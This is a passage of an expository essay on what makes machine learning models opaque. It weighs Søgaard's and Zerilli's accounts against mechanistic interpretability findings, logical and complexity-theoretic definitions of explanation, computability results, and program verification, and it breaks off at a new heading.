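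Nonlinearity fails the test as well, since the tree for boxes and cylinders is nonlinear and an expert could build it by hand from the training cases. Nonlinear steps are also familiar from daily life. Many tax systems, for instance, apply a different rate above a threshold. To show that people can follow more than one such step, Søgaard gives this example:

- If x > 30, then f(x) = 3x + 4. Otherwise f(x) = x.
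- If f(x) > 15, then g(x) = 4f(x) + 3. Otherwise g(x) = x.

| x | f(x) | g(x) | Rule for this range of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Up to 15: g(x) = x |
| 20 | 20 | 4 × 20 + 3 = 83 | Above 15 and up to 30: g(x) = 4x + 3 |
| 40 | 3 × 40 + 4 = 124 | 4 × 124 + 3 = 499 | Above 30: g(x) = 12x + 19 |

Søgaard calls these steps ReLUs, although they jump at their thresholds and a ReLU, the function max(0, z), is continuous. This difference does not affect his point that the result is easy to follow. He grants that a long sequence of such steps would be opaque, but attributes the opacity to the sequence's length, and so to size.

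Length does not make a model opaque if every step is linear. If f(x) = 3x + 4 and g(x) = 4f(x) + 3, then g(x) = 12x + 19. A thousand linear steps still reduce to one multiplication and one addition, whereas a thousand nonlinear steps may not simplify in this way. In this example, neither length nor nonlinearity is enough to make a model opaque, but the two together can be, and a test that adds one property at a time cannot detect this.

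Søgaard uses *instrumentality* for a network's reliance on internal quantities that have no defined meaning. He compares a hidden unit to mass, the product of volume and density. A small decision tree that tests an object's mass is as clear as one that tests its colour, and someone with the data can compute the mass by hand. The comparison makes hidden units seem slightly easier to understand than they are, because people already have the concept of mass, while an engineer has to work out that h1 in the nine-number network counts properties. With two inputs, however, this takes only a few minutes. Humphreys's definition did not settle whether the network is opaque, but under Søgaard's it is not inference-opaque, because an expert who tabulates the four objects can explain its labels.

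### The order of the training cases

*Incrementality* means that a model learns from successive small batches of data, whose order may affect the result. Søgaard argues that incrementality does not affect inference-opacity. A network's random starting values could, by an extraordinary coincidence, be identical to the final values of a trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, although only one had been trained.

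The order of the training cases does matter for training-opacity. For example, a perceptron might have a threshold of 0 and two weights that both start at 0. If it outputs 0 for a case with label 1, the learning algorithm adds the case's features to the weights. The training set consists of the cases (1, 2) and (2, 1), both with label 1.

| Order of the cases | Weights after the first case | Weights after the second case | Output for the new case (3, −2) |
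|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 − 4 = −1, so 0 |
| (2, 1), then (1, 2) | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 6 − 2 = 4, so 1 |

In either order, the perceptron already gets the second case right, so its weights do not change again. Yet the two orders produce models that classify a new case differently. Søgaard concludes that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque, since millions of cases may have affected each parameter and developers often do not record the order. He makes an exception for incremental algorithms that guarantee the same result in any order, such as ID5R, which builds decision trees.

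His verdicts on the five properties are as follows:

| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes: nobody can keep a million relevant words in mind | No: each Naive Bayes parameter is still a simple count |
| Continuity | No: a small Naive Bayes classifier is clear | No: its probabilities come from counting |
| Nonlinearity | No: a small decision tree is clear | No: an expert can build the tree by hand |
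| Instrumentality | No: a tree can test a compound quantity such as mass | No: such a quantity need not hide how the model arose |
| Incrementality | No: an untrained network could be identical to a trained one | Yes, unless the algorithm guarantees the same result in any order |

One can object to the last verdict, because the perceptron learned incrementally and its weights depend on the order of the cases, yet the small table above explains exactly where they came from. Incrementality thus fails the test in the same way as nonlinearity. Søgaard could reply that real training involves far more cases, but he dismissed long sequences of ReLUs as a matter of size, and so is this. He could also point to the missing training record, but a Naive Bayes classifier also becomes training-opaque if the bank deletes its training set, even though the order of the cases never mattered. If the record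 is complete, the remaining difficulty is the number of updates, which comes to a trillion when a million batches each adjust a million parameters. Training opacity then comes from the size of the training history, just as the other kind of opacity comes from the size of the model.

Accidents other than order also affect training. Søgaard mentions in a footnote that *k*-means, a method for sorting data into clusters, is training-opaque because its result depends on randomly chosen starting points.

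### Does linearity make a model intelligible?

The philosopher John Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives linearity a larger role. He calls a model *fathomable* (Lipton's "simulatable") if a person can take in the whole of it at once, and *intelligible* if a person can inspect it, though perhaps not all at once. Every technical system is at least *tractable*, meaning that it consists of well-defined operations that a computer can carry out. A simple linear model is fathomable. A linear model with very many features is still intelligible, because only practical limits such as working memory prevent a person from taking it in at once. Zerilli considers both deep networks and human beings merely tractable.

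Søgaard argues against Zerilli with a small decision tree that takes the Naive Bayes classifier's probability for label 1 and returns "confident" if it is above 0.8 or below 0.2. For a box the probability is 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, so the tree returns "not confident". For a cylinder it is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17, so the tree returns "confident". The tree is nonlinear, because very high and very low probabilities give the same answer, but it is easy to understand. Søgaard thinks Zerilli would have to call it unintelligible. This misreads Zerilli, who treats linearity as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary. He counts random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and long lists of rules as intelligible, though both are nonlinear.

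Søgaard also points out that a neural network can generally be translated into a decision tree. If trees are intelligible and networks are not, he argues, only size can explain the difference. This is a better objection, because Zerilli accepts even long lists of rules. But each branch of the translated tree would test whether a weighted sum of many inputs exceeds a threshold, rather than something like whether the object is red. A reader could not understand the tree branch by branch, as they could an ordinary list of rules.

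Zerilli attributes the opacity of networks to a combination of nonlinear relationships, a very large number of features, and parameters that the system learns largely by itself. He stresses how hard it is to disentangle the effects of many interacting inputs. Interaction alone does not make a model hard to follow. The example of boxes and cylinders is easy to follow even though the effect of colour depends on shape. But interaction makes the difficulty grow much faster as the number of features increases. A linear rule for 30 yes-or-no features needs at most 31 numbers, one for each feature and one for the threshold. If the features can interact without restriction, each of more than a billion combinations may have its own label.

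### Do the properties matter together?

Søgaard considers the objection that networks are opaque because they have all five properties at once. He replies that many networks lack at least one, since some leave out nonlinear functions and others use only binary parameters. All relevant networks share only size, instrumentality and incrementality. Other algorithms also have these three, including online random forests, which update their trees as new cases arrive. People usually consider these forests transparent.

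This reply casts doubt on Søgaard's own conclusion, because size cannot be sufficient for inference-opacity if large online forests are transparent. He then discusses only *small* online forests. These show that instrumentality and incrementality together are not sufficient, but they don't show whether any combination that includes size is.

He also reports finding no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and he proposes that none exists, which he calls a bold empirical hypothesis. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out from a network's weights and internal activity which algorithm it carries out, and since 2023 they have produced a good deal of evidence on this hypothesis.

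### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs, but it could add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call such late generalisation *grokking*.

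Nobody had told the network how to add. Nanda and colleagues found that it places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/113. The network combines the angles for a and b with the rules of trigonometry, and then computes the following quantity for every possible answer c:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which makes the right answer stand out more.

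The researchers tested this account by changing the network. Of the 512 hidden units in its main layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing their values with those from the formula raised the network's loss by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing everything else improved its performance.

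Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort", so experts could not explain the network at a glance. Its dimensions imply about 227,000 parameters, and Søgaard considers even 50,000 too many. The network therefore fits his view that size causes inference-opacity, although it also turned out to have a short summary.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount that a later group found networks that average the positions on the circle instead of adding the angles, and that one network could use both methods. McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number below 91. If the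 remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the circle method in a recurrent network, which processes its input one item at a time and reuses the same weights.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote that earlier work had not fully explained how the units together produce the right answer. They studied a simpler network, with 512 hidden units, that adds numbers modulo 23, as on a clock with 23 hours. Each unit gives a noisy signal, but units with the same frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel as in a majority vote.

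Experts have also explained the same type of network in conflicting ways. The networks have one hidden layer and learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and carrying out any two in succession has the same effect as a single one. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the networks combine rearrangements by multiplying matrices that represent them. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) claimed to have completely reverse-engineered such networks and found a different algorithm, which sorts the rearrangements into families. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both groups had overlooked.

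Wu and colleagues judged each explanation by whether it helped prove a network's accuracy without testing the network on all 14,400 input pairs. The earlier explanations yielded no useful guarantee. With their own explanation, they could prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Everyone involved could read every weight, so they disagreed because they interpreted the weights differently.

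### Ten, 32 and 432 parameters

Much smaller networks provide a harder test of Søgaard's hypothesis. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

| Length of sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC achieved |
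|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Full understanding |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full understanding |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial understanding, despite substantial effort |

ARC explained the smallest network by dividing all pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, a weighted difference between the two numbers determines which position the network selects. In four regions, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the weights should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, which accounts for the network's rare errors.

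This method is no longer practical for the network with 432 parameters, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC worked out what five of the network's 16 hidden units do. One, for instance, keeps track of the largest of the numbers before the most recent one. The researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but they could not match most of the trained network's units to those of the handmade one. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), ARC's Jacob Hilton still described such models as potentially "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

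ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's. It requires researchers to deduce a network's accuracy from its weights without running it on sample inputs. To count as full understanding, the deduction must also leave no more unexplained coincidence than training could have put into the network. ARC measures this in bits, and its explanation of the smallest network used about 40. An easier goal is to deduce the accuracy as precisely as one could estimate it from samples with the same amount of computing. ARC has not reached even this goal for the network with 432 parameters. Nanda and colleagues did not have to meet either requirement, so these results do not show that the 432-parameter network is harder to understand than the one with 227,000.

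Søgaard's definition only requires experts to say why, in general, the network gives its outputs, but they cannot do even that if they do not know what 11 of its 16 hidden units contribute. So the network is a good candidate for a small model that is inference-opaque. Søgaard could reply that the network is not small, because 432 numbers are too many to keep in mind. But a list of 432 shop prices is not opaque, because each price can be understood by itself. In the recurrent network, nearly every weight affects what the others do, and the network applies most of them again at each of the ten steps. Søgaard accepts in a footnote that parameters can play more or less complex roles, but still attributes the opacity to their number. If "small" means small enough for experts to follow, his hypothesis is true by definition.

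*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that, for wide, untrained layered networks with random weights, researchers can deduce the average output from the weights more efficiently than they can estimate it from samples. By this measure, a large random network can be easier to analyse than a tiny trained one, so size alone does not explain the difficulty either. The random network's weights have no special structure, so statistical regularities are enough to analyse it, whereas training can produce structure that researchers have to discover.

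### Several features in one unit

Hidden units are particularly hard to interpret if they do not stand for one thing each. Søgaard mentions an argument by Nelson Elhage and colleagues from 2022 that networks encode concepts through *superposition*, which means that several features share the same units. In the simplest case, two features share one unit:

h = x1 − x2

y1 = max(0, h)

y2 = max(0, −h)

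The aim is to recover x1 and x2 from h. If only the first feature is present, h is 1, and the formulas correctly give y1 = 1 and y2 = 0. If only the second is present, h is −1, and they correctly give y1 = 0 and y2 = 1. If both are present, h is 0, and they wrongly give y1 = 0 and y2 = 0, as if neither were present. Sharing a unit therefore works well as long as the two features rarely occur together.

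The unit h does not represent any single feature, but anyone who reads the three formulas can see how it works. By Søgaard's test, superposition alone does not make a model inference-opaque. Still, it weakens his comparison between hidden units and mass, because "mass" always means the same thing. In a layer where a thousand features share a hundred units, an engineer could not interpret the units one at a time. A single feature may also be spread across many units, as in the addition network, where 44 units share the frequency 14.

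### "On inspection" and "in general"

Søgaard's definitions do not specify how long an inspection may take or which tools experts may use. The addition network is inference-opaque if experts may only read the weights, but largely transparent if they may spend months analysing it with a computer. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* challenges people to work out what a small trained network does, suggesting that a quick look is not enough. Near the end of his article, Søgaard borrows Beisbart's phrase "in a reasonable amount of time", but he does not say how much time is reasonable. Whether a network counts as opaque may therefore change when somebody develops a better method, even though the network's size stays the same.

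"Why" can be ambiguous too. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, participants in a research contest explain how a transformer produced its labels, but they could not recover the rule its creator had used to label the training data because, they argue, the network had never learned it. An expert could therefore understand the network's inferences completely and still not know what its developers had tried to teach it.

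The phrase "in general" leaves open how many exceptions an explanation may have. The account of the addition network fits 433 of 512 units well and the other 79 less well. This is probably enough to explain why the network adds correctly, but might not be enough to explain a rare mistake.

For training-opacity, the phrase makes an even bigger difference. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks to combine rearrangements of five objects. They used the whole training set at every step, so the order of the cases could not matter. Chance still had a large effect, and the networks took between 27,600 and 160,500 steps to generalise. But the researchers could calculate before training that the networks' 120-dimensional internal representations would settle in one of two 16-dimensional subspaces. When they confined a network to that subspace from the start,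 it typically needed about 150 steps instead of 64,050.

An expert can therefore explain in general how training shapes these networks without a record of each step, but cannot explain why a particular weight has the value it does. In He and colleagues' addition network, likewise, the random starting values determine which frequency each unit adopts. Researchers cannot count on such regularities for every task. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined thousands of recurrent networks and found that networks that perform a task equally well can develop very different internal solutions. An explanation of how one network developed its solution may therefore be of little use in explaining another's.

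## Do other formal definitions give the same verdict?

Søgaard's definitions leave open what counts as an inspection. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed definitions that leave less to judgement. The IPO definition refers to an agent's justifications, while these refer to the functions an agent cannot rule out, the work needed to answer a question about a model, or a digital computer's ability to carry out a calculation on real numbers.

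### Uncertainty about the function

Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, interpret a black box as an agent's uncertainty about which function a classifier computes. Their models consist of a set S of possible inputs, each a combination of yes-or-no features, and a set Φ of functions that assign a label to every input in S. Φ contains the functions that the agent has not ruled out. If only one is left, the classifier is a white box to her. Otherwise it is a black box. The logic has two main operators:

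- **□I φ** is true if φ holds for every input in S, while the function stays the same.
- **□F φ** is true if φ holds for every function in Φ, while the input stays the same. It expresses what the agent knows about the classifier's treatment of that input.

There are 16 ways to assign the labels 0 and 1 to the four coloured objects. Suppose an engineer has tested two of the objects and found that the blue box gets 1 and the blue cylinder gets 0. Each test halves the number of functions she has to consider, so four remain:

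| Function that gives the label 1 to | Blue box | Blue cylinder | Red box | Red cylinder | Why the blue box gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue boxes only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | It is blue and a box |
| Red cylinders and blue boxes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | It is blue and a box |
| All boxes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | It is a box |
| Everything except blue cylinders | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is a box |

The last column gives what Liu and Lorini call an *abductive explanation*, a set of the object's features that guarantees its label, whatever its other features are, and contains no unnecessary feature. The engineer knows that the blue box gets 1, but she cannot explain why. "It is a box" does not guarantee the label under the first two functions, and "it is blue and a box" contains an unnecessary feature under the other two. An objective explanation exists, because the classifier computes one of these functions,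 but she has no subjective one. The companion framework in *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) treats every classifier as a white box, and an abductive explanation always exists there.

If the engineer now tests the red box and gets 0, only the first two functions remain. The explanation for the blue box's label is the same under both, so she can explain that label. The classifier is still a black box to her, because she does not yet know how it labels a red cylinder.

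In Liu and Lorini's own example, an author submits a paper to a conference where software decides on acceptance based on whether a paper is significant, original, clear and anonymous. The author knows that the software accepts papers with all four properties, that gaining a property never turns an acceptance into a rejection, and that every paper that is not anonymous is rejected. These three facts reduce the number of possible functions from 65,536 to 19, and they already let her explain the rejection of any paper that is not anonymous. Suppose her own paper is significant, original and anonymous but unclear, and she learns that the software accepts every original, anonymous paper. She can then infer that either anonymity alone or originality and anonymity together explains her acceptance, but she can't tell which. Liu and Lorini represent such learning with a further operator, which removes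 from Φ every function that violates the new information for at least one input.

The function that the classifier computes always belongs to Φ, so agents in this logic can be ignorant but never mistaken. The logic therefore cannot represent the engineer with two wrong manuals, to whom the classifier was transparent under the 2023 version of the IPO definition. It also cannot represent an engineer who trusts the manual for an older version of the classifier, although such engineers exist.

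The two logics agree in another respect. The decision tree and the nine-number network compute the same function on the four objects, so Liu and Lorini count them as the same classifier, which is a white box to anyone who has tested all four objects. Testing every input is impractical for a large classifier, but an agent who has a copy of the weights can rule out every function except one without testing anything, so even a network with a billion weights is a white box to her.

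### The cost of an answer

Lipton's simulatability takes the agent's work into account, since a person must be able to finish the calculation in reasonable time. The nine-number network easily meets this standard, but a network with a billion weights does not. Decision trees are harder to judge. In a balanced tree with a million leaves, a person needs only about 20 tests to classify one input, but nobody could read the whole tree.

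Simulating a model also answers only one question, which is what label an input gets. People who receive a decision often want to know something else. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models by how much work a computer needs to answer such questions. Suppose a bank gives applicants 3 points for having a job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and accepts those with at least 3 points. This rule is a perceptron. An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor has 5 points, and the bank accepts her. Barceló and colleagues consider three main questions:

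- **Smallest change.** How few features would have to change to change the label? Here the answer is one, since without the job she would have only 2 points.
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** How few of her features guarantee the label, whatever the others are? Again the answer is one, because the job alone brings 3 points.
- **Counting.** If we fix some features, how many of the possible applicants does the bank accept? Applicants with savings can have 2, 3, 5 or 6 points, so it accepts three out of four.

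They also examine the simpler task of checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason.

With three features, anyone can answer these questions by trying all the combinations. Complexity theory describes how the work grows with the size of the model, and sorts problems into classes:

- **PTIME** contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square.
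- **NP** contains yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if somebody supplies a solution. For example, if someone claims that changing three features would change the label, the computer can make the changes and run the model.
- **coNP** contains problems in which a computer can quickly confirm a "no". A single counterexample proves that a set of features is not a sufficient reason.
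- **Σ₂ᵖ** (sigma-two-p) contains problems such as whether there is a set of three features that guarantees the label for *all* values of the others. Even if somebody supplies the right set, confirming it may be hard.
- **#P** (sharp-P) contains problems of counting solutions instead of finding one.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method solves the complete problems of the last four classes.

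Barceló and colleagues apply this to perceptrons, to multilayer networks that use the function max(0, z), and to decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, but its branches can merge. No path through it tests the same feature twice.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
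| Checking a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Counting | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No type of model lets a computer answer every question quickly. For a perceptron, a computer can rank the features by how many points they contribute to the decision and try the most important ones first. This quickly finds the smallest change and the smallest sufficient reason. Ranking does not help with counting, because many different combinations of features may reach the threshold. For a decision diagram, a computer can count by adding up the results from the leaves to the top. But it has no such shortcut for finding the smallest sufficient reason, even in an ordinary decision tree. Barceló and colleagues therefore conclude that both types are more interpretable than multilayer networks, without ranking one above the other.

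Counting is harder for multilayer networks than for perceptrons, although the table rates them the same. For a perceptron, a computer can count efficiently if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the bank's rule, and can approximate the count efficiently whatever the weights. It can do neither for multilayer networks. The smallest change is also harder to find in networks with 36 layers than in networks with 6, given a further assumption about complexity classes and a limit on the number of digits in each weight. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to how many features could change *without* changing the label, which is also easier to find for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks.

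These results measure the work against the size of the model, which can flatter trees. The rule "both or neither" gives the label 1 to objects with an even number of two properties. For the corresponding rule with 30 properties, a decision tree needs more than a billion leaves, because every path has to test every property. A network can compute the same rule with 30 hidden units and fewer than 1,000 parameters. A method that takes one step per leaf counts as fast for the tree, but it takes over a billion steps. (A decision diagram stays small here because it can merge branches.)

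### One decision or all of them

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compare questions about a single input with *global* questions about all inputs. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the label of every input, whatever the values of the other features. For the bank's applicant, her job alone was sufficient, but the global sufficient reason contains all three features, because a guarantor changes the label for someone with savings and no job.

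One might expect the global question always to be harder. This is true only of perceptrons:

| Finding the smallest sufficient reason | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | PTIME |
| Perceptrons | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer networks | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

An input can have an enormous number of sufficient reasons that contain no unnecessary feature, and a computer may have to search through them to find the smallest. Bassan and colleagues prove that a classifier has only one *global* reason of this kind. It consists of every feature that can, by itself, change the label of at least one input, so a computer can find it by checking features one by one instead of searching through sets of features.

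For perceptrons, it is already hard to check whether a single feature can ever affect the decision. Suppose the bank gave 5 points for a job, 5 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and required 5. The job and the savings could add up only to 0, 5 or 10, so the guarantor's point would never change the decision. With many features of different weights, checking one feature means finding out whether any combination of the others falls just short of the threshold. This is a version of the *subset-sum problem*, a standard example of a hard problem.

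A global sufficient reason identifies the relevant features but not the rule. For the coloured objects it consists of colour and shape, and it would be the same if the classifier gave the label 1 only to blue boxes.

### Votes and circuits

Zerilli counts random forests as intelligible because people can inspect their trees. But Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) show in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that explaining a forest's decisions can be far harder than explaining a single tree's. For one tree, a computer can find the smallest change to an input that alters the decision, and count the inputs with certain feature values that get the same decision, both in polynomial time. When many trees vote, the first problem becomes NP-complete and the second #P-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the decision, is NP-complete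 for one tree and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for many.

The difficulty persists even if no tree exceeds a fixed size. Bassan and colleagues attribute it to the vote among the trees. Using fewer trees helps, except with finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. Bassan and colleagues' methods take roughly mᵏ steps for k trees with m leaves each, or about a million steps for three trees with 100 leaves each and 10²⁰⁰ for a hundred such trees. The researchers therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter, although a person might well find the shallow ones easier to read.

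Combining just two perceptrons is enough to make the smallest change hard to find. If one accepts applicants with at least 50 points and the other accepts those with at most 50, an applicant needs exactly 50 to pass both, and finding a combination with an exact total is the subset-sum problem again. Combining multilayer networks adds no new kind of difficulty, because a single multilayer network can include all of them and compute their vote.

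So far the questions have concerned only features and labels. In 2025 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find *circuits*, the parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. In the nine-number network, h1 alone produces the right label for three of the four objects, because h2 is 0 for them, but the red cylinder needs both units. Searching through two units is easy, but 512 units have about 10¹⁵⁴ subsets, and Adolfi and colleagues found many versions of the search intractable for multilayer networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automatic searches for circuits with provable guarantees. These searches take longer when they give a stronger guarantee that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

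These are the only questions in this group whose answers depend on how a model works inside. The decision tree has no h1 or h2, so if it can be said to have circuits at all, they are not the network's. The smallest change, the sufficient reasons and the counts are the same for the tree and the network, though finding them can take more work for one than for the other.

### What digital hardware can carry out

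Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, start from *algorithmic transparency*, a legal and policy demand that lawmakers, operators, users and other affected people can see which factors determine an algorithm's decision. They argue that nobody can guarantee this if the computer itself introduces another factor. A digital computer may do so when it calculates with real numbers, because it works with finite approximations of them. Boche and colleagues therefore call a computer implementation of an algorithm transparent if it does not alter the function that the algorithm realises.

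For an implementation on a digital computer to be transparent, its result must not depend on which sequence of approximations represents the input. A program might receive the number 1 as 1, 1, 1, … or as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, …, and its outputs have to approach the same value in both cases. According to the paper's main theorem, a function has a transparent implementation on a digital computer if and only if it is *Borel–Turing computable*. This means that a single program can turn any such sequence for an input into a sequence for the output, with an error as small as the user asks for.

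Some very simple rules fail this test. The bank's original rule refuses anyone who asks for more than three times their yearly income. Suppose an applicant asks for exactly three times their income, and the program receives the ratio as a series of approximations: 3.1, 3.01, 3.001 and so on. However many it reads, the true ratio could still be slightly above 3, so it can never safely answer "accept". The rule therefore has no transparent implementation on real numbers, even though every employee understands it.

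*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) proves this for classifiers in general. If the inputs form an unbroken range of real numbers, no classifier that uses more than one label is computable. No program can reliably recognise every input that a computable substitute mislabels, either. The problem disappears if there is a gap between the classes. If every ratio were below 2 or above 4, for instance, a rough approximation of the ratio would be enough. It also disappears if the bank rounds all amounts to whole euros and sets an upper limit, because a program can then store the answer for each of the finitely many inputs.

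A trained network's numerical output passes the test because the network computes it through additions, multiplications and other computable steps. The network fails when a threshold turns that number into a label. Training can also fail, because for every learning algorithm there are networks whose function it cannot recover exactly from samples, though an algorithm can match the training data as closely as desired.

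Boche, Fono and Kutyniok apply their theorem to reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, as in magnetic resonance imaging. They show that no digital program can solve two standard formulations of this problem in general. An idealised machine that stores real numbers exactly could solve one of them for real-valued data, but it is unclear whether anyone can build such a machine.

Boche and colleagues present their condition as a minimum requirement, and it is weak for the purpose they describe. A network with a billion weights can satisfy it even when nobody sees how any factor contributed to the output. Like Creel's structural transparency, the condition concerns the relation between an algorithm and its implementation. But it requires only that the code realise the algorithm, while Creel also requires somebody to know how the code does so.

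### Verdicts on one tree and one network

The table applies the definitions to the decision tree and the nine-number network for coloured objects.

| Definition | Decision tree | Nine-number network | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO definition, 2023 version | Transparent to anyone who has tested all four objects | The same | The agent's evidence |
| White box (Liu and Lorini) | Black box after two tests, white box after four | The same | The functions the agent has ruled out |
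| Simulatability (Lipton) | Simulatable in two steps | Simulatable with a little arithmetic | The length of the calculation and human ability |
| Cost of explanations (Barceló and colleagues) | No verdict on a single model | No verdict on a single model | How the work grows for a whole type of model |
| Transparent implementation (Boche and colleagues) | Transparent for the four objects, but not if colour is a real number with a cut-off | Transparent for the four objects; for real-valued colours, the number y passes but a label with a cut-off does not | The function and its possible inputs |

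Of the four objects, the tree and the network get the same verdict under every definition in the table. They also do under Søgaard's definition, since an expert can explain both, though explaining the network takes slightly longer.

The definitions differ much more in the role they give to the agent. In Liu and Lorini's logic, two employees can have different sets Φ for the same program, so the program can be a white box to one and a black box to the other. The objective explanation of a label, however, depends only on the function. The computational complexity that Barceló and colleagues calculate and the computability of a function are also the same for everyone. Simulatability lies in between because it refers to what human beings can do, but not to what any particular person knows.

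An engineer who has the weights of a large network has all the information that Liu and Lorini's definition requires, but finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single label is a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem. This comes close to Humphreys's concern about simulations.

However, it does not prove that her network is essentially opaque. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis focuses on the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to explain than the hardest one of its size. Judging her network would require an estimate of how long the calculation takes for its weights and a limit on how long she can wait. An engineer with a month and a data centre might be able to compute an explanation that an applicant with two weeks to appeal could not.

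## Why are classifiers harder to verify than written algorithms?

An engineer who cannot explain a network's labels may still want to know whether they are right. With an ordinary program, she can sometimes prove that the output is right. To *verify* a program is to show that it meets a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program should do, independent of how it does it. Verifying a program is different from following it, because a programmer can follow every line of a program that has a bug, and a user can rely on a colleague's proof without reading the code. For a short written algorithm, however, the proof consists mostly of reasons why each step is right, so anyone who understands the proof also understands the algorithm.

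### A proof for Euclid's algorithm

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without a remainder. It repeats a single step, which replaces the pair (x, y) with the pair (y, r), where r is the remainder when x is divided by y. When the second number reaches 0, the first number is the answer. For 48 and 18, the algorithm runs like this:

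| Current pair | Division | Next pair |
|---|---|---|
| (48, 18) | 48 = 2 × 18 + 12 | (18, 12) |
| (18, 12) | 18 = 1 × 12 + 6 | (12, 6) |
| (12, 6) | 12 = 2 × 6 + 0 | (6, 0) |
| (6, 0) | – | Stop: the answer is 6 |

One example does not prove that the algorithm always works. The proof uses an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that the current pair has the same common divisors as the original pair.

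1. **Each step preserves the invariant.** The division gives x = q·y + r for some whole number q, so any number that divides y and r also divides x. It also gives r = x − q·y, so any number that divides x and y also divides r.
2. **The algorithm stops.** The remainder is always smaller than y. The second number therefore shrinks at every step, and a whole number that keeps shrinking without becoming negative must reach 0.
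3. **The answer is right.** When the pair is (g, 0), its greatest common divisor is g, because every positive number divides 0. By the invariant, g is also the greatest common divisor of the original pair.

These few lines cover infinitely many inputs. They do not rule out a typo in the code or a flipped bit during a run, but a programmer could verify the code in much the same way.

The proof depends on a specification that mathematicians can state without mentioning the algorithm. It also depends on knowing that the algorithm divides because division preserves the common divisors. The proof treats division as a separate part, assuming only that the division routine returns the right remainder. Somebody else can verify that routine against its own specification.

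### What a dog classifier lacks

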